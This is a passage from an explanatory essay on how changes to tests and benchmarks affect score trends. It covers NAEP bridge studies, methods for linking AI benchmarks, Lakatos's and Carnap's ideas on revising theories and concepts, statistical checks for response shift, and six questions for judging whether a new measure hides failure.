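The bridge study made a large real decline very unlikely. It also counts against Chall's explanation, because a lasting move away from phonics should have kept scores low in 1988, when they recovered. But nobody could give the old version to the pupils of 1986, so the correction assumes that the difference between the versions was the same in both years. Zwick and colleagues admitted that the results were "not fully understood". A slight real decline remains possible, and the study couldn't show whether phonics contributed to it, because it didn't compare ways of teaching.

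NAEP never added the 1986 reading scores to its trend. On the official chart, the line goes straight from 1984 to 1988.

### The long-term trend series

NAEP also addresses the dilemma by running two assessments. ETS introduced its new design in 1984 but also tested a smaller sample using the old procedures, including tape recordings that paced pupils through the booklet. The smaller assessment became the long-term trend series. According to Haertel, its content still follows reading objectives written in 1979–80 and mathematics objectives written in 1981–82.

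Even this series eventually had to change. NCES's *NAEP 2004 Trends in Academic Progress* acknowledges that by 2004 the series contained questions from the late 1960s. NCES replaced dated material, stopped using the tapes, removed "I don't know" as an answer and allowed extra help for pupils with disabilities. It ran the old and new versions side by side that year, found that the results differed by only a few points, and kept the same scale.

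The series therefore allows comparisons across more than half a century. In 2025, 71 per cent of 9-year-olds could at least find facts in simple texts and make inferences from them, up from 59 per cent in 1971, according to NCES's *Reading and Mathematics Scores Improve for 9-Year-Old Students* (2026). The average for 13-year-olds did not differ significantly from 1971. Pupils still take the test on paper, and most of the reading questions are multiple-choice.

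#### What a fixed test can miss

The main NAEP assessment adopted new frameworks in the early 1990s, with more demanding questions. Shepard describes a study by Beaton and Chromy that set mathematics scores on the main and long-term trend assessments equal in 1990 and followed them for nearly 20 years. Scores rose faster on the main assessment, especially in fourth grade. Schools were putting more emphasis on mathematical reasoning, and the long-term trend assessment, made up mostly of simpler questions, was less able to measure any improvement in it. In reading, the two series showed no significant difference, although the main assessment was more demanding there too.

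A link between two tests can also go out of date. In mathematics, a conversion based on the 1990 results would have become less accurate each year as pupils improved more on one test than on the other.

Main NAEP later had the same problem. Many states adopted standards that concentrated on fewer topics, and their fourth-grade tests gave almost no weight to data and statistics, which made up 10 per cent of NAEP's mathematics score. Enis Dogan of NCES recalculated scores for nine city districts using the weights from state tests. The districts' 2017 fourth-grade scores were 1.1 to 4.6 points higher with the state weights, and the typical effect grew from 0.5 points in 2013 to 2.3 in 2019.

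Shepard takes this as a sign that NAEP was missing progress on what schools now taught. The original scores weren't wrong, though. If pupils learn more about numbers and less about data, their average score can rise or fall depending on how much each topic counts.

### New frameworks and new devices in 2026

NAEP made two large changes at once in 2026. It gave the first tests under its new reading and mathematics frameworks, and most pupils took them on their schools' devices instead of ones that NAEP brought. A familiar laptop might raise scores, while a small screen or slow connection might lower them. NAEP also introduced automated scoring in reading.

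Testing ended on 20 March. The National Assessment Governing Board's *Official Summary of Quarterly Governing Board Meeting* (2026), from May, mentions bridge studies planned for the change of devices, with results due in early 2027. K-12 Dive reports that the study would compare scores on NAEP's devices with scores on schools' devices. NAEP had done something similar two years earlier, when it switched some pupils from Microsoft tablets to Chromebooks.

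Comparing devices shows the effect of the device only if both groups answer the same questions. Measuring the new framework's effect requires a second comparison, between old and new questions on the same kind of device. NCES says it will check that any change in scores reflects what pupils know rather than the device or the framework. It gives these extra analyses as a reason for the later release date.

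Shepard, writing before the change, doubted that bridge studies are good at detecting a new construct. A new version keeps a substantial share of the old questions, which makes similar results more likely. Questions on skills that schools haven't begun to teach may also seem merely hard at first. These skills show up as a separate ability only once some pupils have learned them. In nearly every bridge study so far, NAEP has decided it could continue the trend.

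Shepard gives three reasons for starting a new trend in 2026: the existing trends went back more than 30 years, research on learning had moved on, and another chance was unlikely for at least a decade. The argument against is that policymakers mostly need to compare 2026 with 2024 and 2028, and the questions would change only slightly between those years. Shepard prefers small, frequent updates, but she warns that researchers can't then assume the construct has stayed the same over decades, because changes that are each too small to notice can add up to a different test.

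If NCES continues the reading trend in 2027, that will be fairly good evidence that the 2024 and 2026 scores are comparable, but much weaker evidence that "reading" means the same thing on the 2026 test as it did in 1992.

### Linking AI benchmarks

Unlike NAEP, which can't give a new test to the 17-year-olds of 1986, AI researchers can run a new benchmark on a model from two years ago, provided that its developer still makes it available. But retesting every old model costs money, and developers often don't do it, which is one reason scores from version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index can't be compared with earlier ones.

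Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, link benchmarks using scores that already exist. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, adapt the idea behind item response theory but treat each benchmark as if it were a single question:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise as models improve, and it is low for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks.

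Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare the other models, even when those were tested on different benchmarks. In an invented example, the old and new benchmarks both have a slope of 2, and the old one has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Score on the old benchmark | Score on the new benchmark | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 1.0 |
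| C | – | 73% | 2.0 |

B's 88 per cent on the old benchmark puts its capability at 1.0. B scores only 27 per cent on the new benchmark, so the new benchmark's difficulty must be 1.5. C's 73 per cent on the new benchmark then puts its capability at 2.0. A and C can now be compared on one scale, although they never took the same test.

The comparison depends on B. Suppose answers to the old benchmark had leaked and B would have scored only 73 per cent without them. B's capability would then be 0.5, the new benchmark's difficulty 1.0 and C's capability 1.5. The leak would therefore have inflated the estimate for C, even though C was never tested on the old benchmark. Ho and colleagues reduce this risk by using many connections and leaving out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

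#### What the combined scale showed

They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score, so most comparisons relied on the links. They set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, Sakaguchi and colleagues' large set of pronoun problems. On this scale, GPT-4 was at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with an uncertainty range of 0.45 to 0.67. A gain of 0.55 is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Progress also seems to have nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This second finding is less certain, because the method Ho and colleagues used falsely detected an acceleration 38 per cent of the time in tests on simulated data that had none.

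They also estimated how much of the progress came from better algorithms. Models trained the same way but with different amounts of computing power show how much capability extra computing adds. At a fixed amount of computing, the leading models gained about 0.3 units a year. By their estimate, the computing needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year. That factor ranges from 1 to 50 depending on which family of models they use, so only the direction is reasonably certain.

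Faults in the benchmarks also distort the scale. The formula sets the maximum score at 100 per cent, but faulty tasks had lowered the highest fair score on SWE-bench Verified to about 84 per cent. The formula therefore underestimates a model that solves every sound task. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is uncertain because few models have scored well on them yet.

### Linking can't show that tests share a construct

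Ho and colleagues assume that a single number can describe a model's capability, though they acknowledge that this isn't true. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than the formula predicted. On GeoBench, which includes images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Poor predictions like these are evidence that two benchmarks measure different abilities.

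On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for 81 per cent of the variation on average. This is not evidence that the benchmarks measure the same ability, because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. Similarly, if researchers measured the height and reading of children aged 6 to 12, a single number called "growth" would predict both quite well, because older children are taller and read better. But that number would not help decide whether a short 10-year-old needs reading lessons.

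A bridge study has the same limit. In the example with the 7-point difference, the new version might have had harder passages, or it might have tested listening as well as reading. The calculation gives 7 either way, and adding 7 points would produce an unbroken trend line, but if the new version also tested listening, the line would no longer describe reading alone.

Finding out which case applies requires comparing what people have to do in the two versions. According to Shepard, NAEP made all its major decisions to start a new trend because experts could see that the framework had changed in substance. In science, for example, it started a new trend because the 2009 framework added space science and spelled out the scientific practices that pupils should be able to use.

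## How to tell a real change of target from one that hides failure

A bridge study can show how much a change of test moved the scores, but not whether there was a good reason for the change. People who replace a target after bad results usually say that the old one was faulty. Every measure has faults, so this is usually true to some extent, even when they only want to escape embarrassment. Scientists face a similar choice when an observation contradicts a theory, and philosophers of science have proposed ways to tell a good revision from an excuse.

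### Revisions that make new predictions

The philosopher Imre Lakatos observed that scientists rarely give up a theory because one observation contradicts it. Newton's laws, for example, predict a planet's position only when combined with other assumptions, such as the masses and positions of nearby bodies. If the planet is somewhere else, either the laws or one of these assumptions must be wrong. Scientists usually keep the central laws, which Lakatos called the hard core, and revise the other assumptions, which he called the protective belt.

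He thought this was often rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* gives the example of Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. It implied a slight yearly shift in the apparent positions of nearby stars, which nobody could detect for almost three centuries because instruments weren't good enough. Astronomers finally measured the shift in 1838.

Education officials whose reading scores fall are in a similar position. They expected a rise because they believed that their teaching worked, that the test measured reading, and that similar pupils took it each year. The scores alone don't show which belief to give up.

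Lakatos judged a series of revisions by the new predictions it produced. He called it progressive if some of them came true, and degenerating if there were none or they all failed. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to work out a comet's orbit from part of its path, and the comet returned decades later, when and where he had predicted. Lakatos contrasted this with Marxism, which had predicted that workers would get poorer and that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialised society. Marxists explained both failures, but in his view they made up each explanation after the event and learned nothing new from it.

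By this standard, the main explanation for NAEP's strange 1986 reading results was a good one. If changes to the test had caused the fall in scores, going back to the 1984 version should have returned them to about their earlier level. The 1988 bridge study tested this prediction and largely confirmed it. If officials had simply blamed the test and replaced it, they would have given the same explanation but no way to check it.

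#### Saving a claim by shrinking it

Lakatos's earlier work, on mathematics, describes another way to protect a claim. According to a rule about polyhedra (solids with flat faces), the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is always 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4.

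A defender of the rule can reply that the hollow cube isn't a proper polyhedron, or can limit the rule to solids without holes or tunnels. This saves the rule but narrows it, and with enough exclusions it would be true only by definition. Excluding solids with tunnels also removes some that fit the formula, such as a cube with a square hole drilled right through it, which has 16 corners, 24 edges and 10 faces.

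Narrowing the definition of reading to word recognition has the same effect. The claim that most children can read becomes easier to defend but means less. That does no harm if everyone knows which definition the claim uses.

### When a new definition changes the subject

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap defended replacing a vague concept with a more exact one, which he called explication. Pinder (2018) gives the example of "planet" in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*. After astronomers discovered Eris, which is more massive than Pluto, they couldn't say whether it was a tenth planet because the word had no accepted definition. They then wrote a definition that excluded both Eris and Pluto.

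Carnap required the new concept to be similar enough to the old one to serve the same purpose. It also had to be precise, simple and fruitful (useful for stating general laws). In his main example, temperature replaces "warmer". The warmer of two objects usually has the higher temperature, but temperature has exact rules of use and appears in the laws of physics.

P. F. Strawson, an English philosopher, objected that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one can't solve problems about the everyday one. Suppose a plate feels warm to one person and cold to another, and they wonder whether it is really warm. They can measure its temperature with a thermometer, but that doesn't explain what "warm" means or why the question seemed puzzling. Strawson wrote that offering the scientific concept as the answer is "to change the subject".

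Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs but too crude for some. Nobody accuses a bacteriologist who uses a microtome, a tool for cutting extremely thin slices, of avoiding the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, finds this reply inadequate because the bacteriologist never had that problem, and a microtome doesn't help someone who wants to learn to use a pocketknife.

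Strawson's charge of changing the subject applies only if the old concept disappears. Maher points out that Carnap wanted to replace a concept only for certain purposes, so physicists can use temperature in the laboratory and still call their dinner warm. Pinder distinguishes between adding a new concept alongside the old one and dropping the old one from the discussion.

The redefinitions of reading and poverty differ in whether they keep the original concept. Catts and Kamhi would keep comprehension under its own name. The British government planned to replace income with worklessness and school results, which don't measure how many children live on low incomes.

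Keeping both concepts for a while also lets researchers compare them. Maher argues that if an exact concept has matched the everyday one in other cases, an answer about the exact concept is also evidence about the everyday one. Similarly, a new reading test can help answer the old question about reading only if researchers have compared its results with those of the old test.

### How thermometers and temperature improved each other

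Keeping the original definition is sometimes a mistake, because people often start measuring a quality before they understand it. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, studied how this happened with temperature.

Early scientists marked a thermometer at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between into equal degrees. But thermometers with different liquids disagreed between those points. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on Chang's book, lists their readings.

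| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

To find out which liquid expands evenly, scientists would have needed to know the true temperature, which would have required a thermometer they could trust.

The French scientist Victor Regnault avoided this problem by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C. This didn't prove that air thermometers were right, but an object can't have two temperatures at once, so a type of thermometer that gives conflicting readings makes a poor standard.

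Agreement between different methods is stronger evidence. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with a thermocouple, which uses the electric current from a heated junction of two metals. According to the NYU notes, he got −40.5°C, and six alcohol thermometers read within half a degree of that. The thermocouple also agreed with an air thermometer. Expanding air, expanding alcohol and an electric current have little in common, so they were unlikely to share an error.

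Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. The HPS Podcast explains that researchers begin from an imperfect position and then use their results to correct it. In thermometry, scientists improved their instruments and their idea of temperature together, and neither had to be right at the beginning.

These changes were legitimate because the reasons for them could have turned out to be wrong. Air thermometers might have disagreed with each other as badly as mercury ones did. Scientists also didn't need the readings to come out high or low, whereas a minister or an AI company usually prefers one result to another.

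Tests of reading comprehension have trouble passing Regnault's check because they often disagree about who the weakest readers are. That disagreement is a good reason to revise the tests, and perhaps the idea that comprehension is a single ability, regardless of the latest scores.

### Six questions to ask about a change

#### Did anyone show the fault independently of the bad result?

People look harder for faults in a test when they dislike the score, which can bias what they find. Suppose a model scores 60 on a test of 100 questions. The grader wrongly rejected five correct answers and wrongly accepted five incorrect ones, so the errors cancel out and 60 is the correct score. A developer who reviews only the failures will find five mistakes and raise the score to 65. The developer would get better evidence by reviewing the passes too, or by using a reviewer who doesn't know the scores.

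#### Did they fix the change before they knew the results?

Anyone who chooses a measure after seeing the results can pick a lucky one, even without meaning to, as with outcome switching in medical trials. Suppose researchers have four equally good ways to score a trial, and chance typically moves each result up or down by 2 points, independently of the others. If they always report the most favourable result, luck will add about 2 points on average. Committing to a measure in a dated plan before seeing the results prevents this. If researchers discover a fault in the measure only later, they can report the result under both the old measure and the new one.

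#### Is the old series still available?

Outsiders who have results on both the old and new measures can work out how much of a gain came from the switch. A year or two of overlap is usually enough for this. Running both tests forever is expensive, and the old one may cover skills that no longer matter.

Results on the old test can mislead too, by making a practice look worse than it is. Koretz and his colleagues found that pupils can do worse on a test once teachers stop preparing them for it.

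#### Can the reformers fail the new measure?

A target that nobody can miss is as uninformative as a rule that covers only the cases it fits. A government can fail to meet a target only if the target has a stated level, a deadline and a real chance of being missed. The 2016 law that replaced Britain's child poverty targets set no level. A goal of at least 50 per cent when the current figure is 55 does set a level, but the government is unlikely to miss it.

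#### Does the new measure predict anything outside itself?

In *Science as Successful Prediction* (University of Washington), an extract from his work, Lakatos accepts a new theory only if it leads to the discovery of new facts that the old one didn't predict. A new reading test meant to measure critical reading should therefore predict something that the old test missed, such as how well pupils judge the evidence in a history lesson. If both tests predict this equally well, the new one may still be cheaper or fairer, but there is no evidence yet that it measures anything more.

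#### Does the original problem still have a measure and an owner?

An owner is a person or office that has to answer for the result. Without one, a problem can remain visible for years while everyone treats it as someone else's job. Britain's figures on low-income children lost their owner in 2016, although the government still publishes them.

The six answers don't add up to a score, because some matter more than others. A new measure that predicts nothing is bad even if its designers announced it years in advance, while failing to publish the old series may be an oversight that they can correct in an afternoon.

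### A statistical check for changed meaning

Sometimes a definition changes unannounced, in the minds of the people answering the questions. Quality-of-life researchers call this response shift, a concept that builds on Golembiewski's work on alpha, beta and gamma change. A patient who has lived with severe pain for a year may rate the same pain lower than she once did.

Oort (2005), in *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change*, described a method for separating such shifts from real changes in health. It applies the equation from the beginning of this subject, score = intercept + loading × construct + error, to each question separately. Verdam, Oort and Sprangers (2021), in *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift*, explain the four steps:

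1. Build a model of which questions measure which quality, and check that it fits the answers from both dates.
2. Require every question to have the same loading and intercept on both dates. If the model then fits much worse, something about the measurement has changed.
3. Let the loadings and intercepts differ one at a time, to find out which of them changed.
4. Allow for those changes and compare the average level of the underlying quality on the two dates.

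| What differs between the dates | What it suggests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A question starts or stops having a loading on a quality | Redefinition | Answers about relationships at work begin to reflect physical health |
| A loading gets larger or smaller | Changed priorities | Anxiety becomes a bigger part of mental health |
| An intercept moves | Recalibration | Patients used to nausea rate the same nausea lower |
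| The average level of the quality moves | Real change | Physical health gets worse |

A hypothetical questionnaire has four questions about fatigue, each with a loading of 2, which means that answers fall by 2 points when fatigue falls by one unit. After treatment, the answers to three questions fall by 2 points and the answer to the fourth falls by 5. An analyst using the method would conclude that fatigue fell by one unit and that patients recalibrated their answers to the fourth question by 3 points.

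If three answers had fallen by 5 points and one by 2, researchers using the method would conclude that fatigue fell by 2.5 units and that the fourth question had shifted the other way. But the same answers would appear if fatigue had fallen by one unit and patients had recalibrated the other three questions. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart from the answers alone, so they have to assume that only a minority of the questions have shifted.

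These methods also assume that most people shift in the same direction (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021, *Critical examination of current response shift methods*). If half the patients become stricter and half more lenient, the average may not change. The methods also treat the hidden quality as the cause of the answers (Testa, Di Cuonzo and colleagues, 2021, *Response shift in health-related quality of life measures*). That makes sense for fatigue, which leads people to report "I feel tired", but nausea may be a cause of poor quality of life rather than a result of it.

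The order of the search can also matter. Verdam and colleagues describe a case in which letting the intercept differ for either "family relations" or "friendships" would improve the model by the same amount, and making one change would make the other unnecessary. They recommend trying several orders and seeing which shifts keep appearing.

Even a consistent shift doesn't prove that the meaning changed, because a treatment may help one symptom more than the rest. Sprangers, Sawatzky and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods*, therefore regard a change in loadings or intercepts as necessary but not sufficient evidence of response shift. Interviews about how people understood the questions can help to show whether the meaning changed.

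#### What the check found in three fatigue trials

*Response Shift After Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Targeting Severe Fatigue* (Müller, Verdam and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to three Dutch trials. The patients had chronic fatigue syndrome (222 people), breast cancer (123) or type 1 diabetes (107), and all answered the same eight questions about fatigue. The therapy tries to change how patients think about being tired, so the researchers expected it to change what the answers meant.

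One question shifted in each of the three trials, and only among patients who had received the therapy. In the chronic fatigue trial, "Physically, I feel exhausted" became less closely related to overall fatigue. In the cancer and diabetes trials, "I tire easily" became more closely related to it. Correcting for these shifts hardly changed the measured benefit. In the chronic fatigue trial, fatigue fell by 1.12 standard deviations with or without the correction. The correction reduced the fall from 1.81 to 1.77 in the cancer trial and from 2.05 to 2.02 in the diabetes trial.

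This is only partly reassuring. If patients had learned to describe every kind of tiredness more mildly, all eight answers would have fallen together and the method would have counted the fall as real improvement. Müller and colleagues also kept searching the cancer and diabetes trials after the overall check in step 2 found no significant shift. They did this to avoid missing small effects, but it raised the risk of finding one by chance.

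Schools could use the same approach on questions that appear in both the old and new versions of a test. *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change* (Verdam, Oort and Sprangers, 2015) extended it to questions with only a few possible answers, so it can be used on individual questions as well as total scores. It can't detect a new cut score, which changes neither loadings nor intercepts. It also can't be used when a government replaces household income with school results, because the two measures share no questions.

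### Splitting a reported gain

When officials change a test and its cut score in the same year, a rise in the pass rate can be divided into parts. In a hypothetical example, a state reports that the share of proficient readers rose from 40 to 55 per cent. In year two, the state gave the old test to one random group of pupils and the new test to another.

| Pupils | Test | Cut score | Pass rate | Difference from the row above |
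|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | Old | Old | 40% | – |
| Year two, first group | Old | Old | 43% | 3 points: improvement |
| Year two, second group | New | Linked to the old one | 47% | 4 points: the new test |
| Year two, second group | New | New | 55% | 8 points: the new cut score |

Only 3 of the 15 points come from pupils doing better on the same test at the same standard. An accurate headline would be that proficiency rose from 40 to 43 per cent under the old standard and is 55 per cent under the new one.

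The linked cut score is the mark on the new test that should be as hard to reach as the old cut score was on the old test. The state set it before the tests, using questions common to both versions. If the link had been perfect, both groups would have had a pass rate of about 43 per cent. The extra 4 points are the difference the link missed, perhaps because the new format helps pupils near the pass mark. If the state had chosen the linked mark by matching the two groups' pass rates, the new test would have seemed to have no effect, and the new cut score would have accounted for all 12 remaining points.

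#### Why the order can matter

The table shows the effect of changing the test first and the cut score second. Suppose the state also works out where the new cut score would fall on the old test, and finds that 49 per cent of the first group would reach it. If the cut score changes first, that change accounts for 6 points (43 to 49), and changing the test accounts for the other 6 (49 to 55).

Both calculations are correct. They differ because the new test helps pupils near the lower mark more than pupils near the higher one, so part of the gain depends on the two changes happening together. The state can report a range, 4 to 6 points for the test and 6 to 8 for the cut score, or the averages, 5 and 7. It shouldn't choose the order of calculation that makes the change in cut score look less important.

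Chance adds more uncertainty. With 2,500 pupils in each group, the 3-point improvement has a margin of error of about 2 points if the year-one figure covers every pupil. The 4-point effect of the test has a margin of nearly 3 points. Both margins are wider if the state samples whole classes, because classmates tend to have similar scores.

The 3-point gain doesn't necessarily mean pupils read better, either. Teachers who were still drilling pupils for the old test could have inflated it. If teachers had already switched to preparing for the new test, the true improvement could be larger than 3 points. Only an independent test can show whether reading improved and by how much.

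### Five cases compared

The six questions give different answers for five of the changes described earlier.

| Question | SWE-bench Verified to Pro | CORE-Bench 1.1 | NAEP's 2026 reading framework | Illinois's 2025 cut scores | PACE's recovery criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence of a fault? | Partly: engineers reviewed only tasks that o3 had trouble with | Yes: checks found unfair failures and unearned passes | Partly: nobody had measured how background aids affect scores | Weak: officials cited three chosen graduates | Weak: the defence seems to confuse the average with the median |
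| Fixed before the results? | No, but models scored lower on Pro | No: the team had seen the agents' answers | Yes: the board approved it in 2021 | No: reviewers saw the likely pass rates | Doubtful: two main results were already public |
| Old series available? | Yes: other groups still ran Verified | Yes: the old leaderboard stayed up | Partly: most passages carry over | Only through counts in a technical report | Not until a tribunal ordered the data's release |
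| Can the reformers fail? | Yes: the best early scores were about 23% | Hardly: top agents score near 100% | Yes: scores can still fall | Yes, but less easily than before | Less easily: some patients met parts of it on entry |
| Predicts something outside? | Not shown | Yes: agents also did well in new fields | Not yet known | Partly: it corresponds to a 63% chance in College Algebra | Weak: the rates fitted earlier studies |
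| Measure and owner? | Uncertain: OpenAI later dropped Pro too | Yes: the same team measures the same ability | Yes: NCES still reports comprehension | Yes: the same agency reports reading | Only through outsiders' reanalysis |

CORE-Bench shows why one bad answer doesn't necessarily mean that a change hides failure. The team could hardly have found some of the faults without seeing the agents' responses, and it corrected faults that had raised scores as well as those that had lowered them.

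In PACE, the late change of target, the weak reason for it and the delay in releasing the data each make the others more suspect. The change would have been easier to accept if the reason had been strong, or if even a weak one had been given before the trial.

Illinois's change is easier to defend as a choice of a new standard than as the correction of an error. Officials may reasonably want "proficient" to mean a 63 per cent chance of success in a college course instead of 75 per cent, and they published counts that let outsiders recalculate the old pass rate. But they presented the old pass mark as a mistake, and their evidence for that was weak.

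### Good measures from people with bad motives

A reformer's motives are a reason to check the evidence, but they don't settle whether the measure is faulty. OpenAI stood to gain from discrediting Pro, but the benchmark's faults would have mattered whoever announced them. Similarly, Duncan Smith was right that the relative poverty measure had a flaw, whatever his motives.

People acting in good faith can also hide a failure. The four-year gap in some English hospitals' waiting-time figures left the public uninformed, whether or not anyone planned a cover-up.

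These questions can't settle some disagreements. Whether a country should care more about children who fall behind the average or about children who can't afford necessities is a choice between values, and no prediction can prove either side wrong. But the questions can show when someone has presented such a choice as a technical repair.

Reformers could also learn to give answers to the questions that look good only on paper. A department can publish the old results on page 200 of an appendix, set a target it is almost sure to meet, and name an owner with no power or budget. Goodhart's law applies to checks on measures as much as to the measures, so someone outside the department has to read what it publishes, including the appendix.

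A new measure also can't have a record of successful predictions at first. Lakatos allowed that a research programme in decline could recover, and he set no deadline for abandoning one. Astronomers could wait until 1838 to see the stars shift, but a school system has to decide within a few years whether its new test is good. The school system can at least write down beforehand what the test should predict and when it will check, and keep collecting results on the old measure until then.
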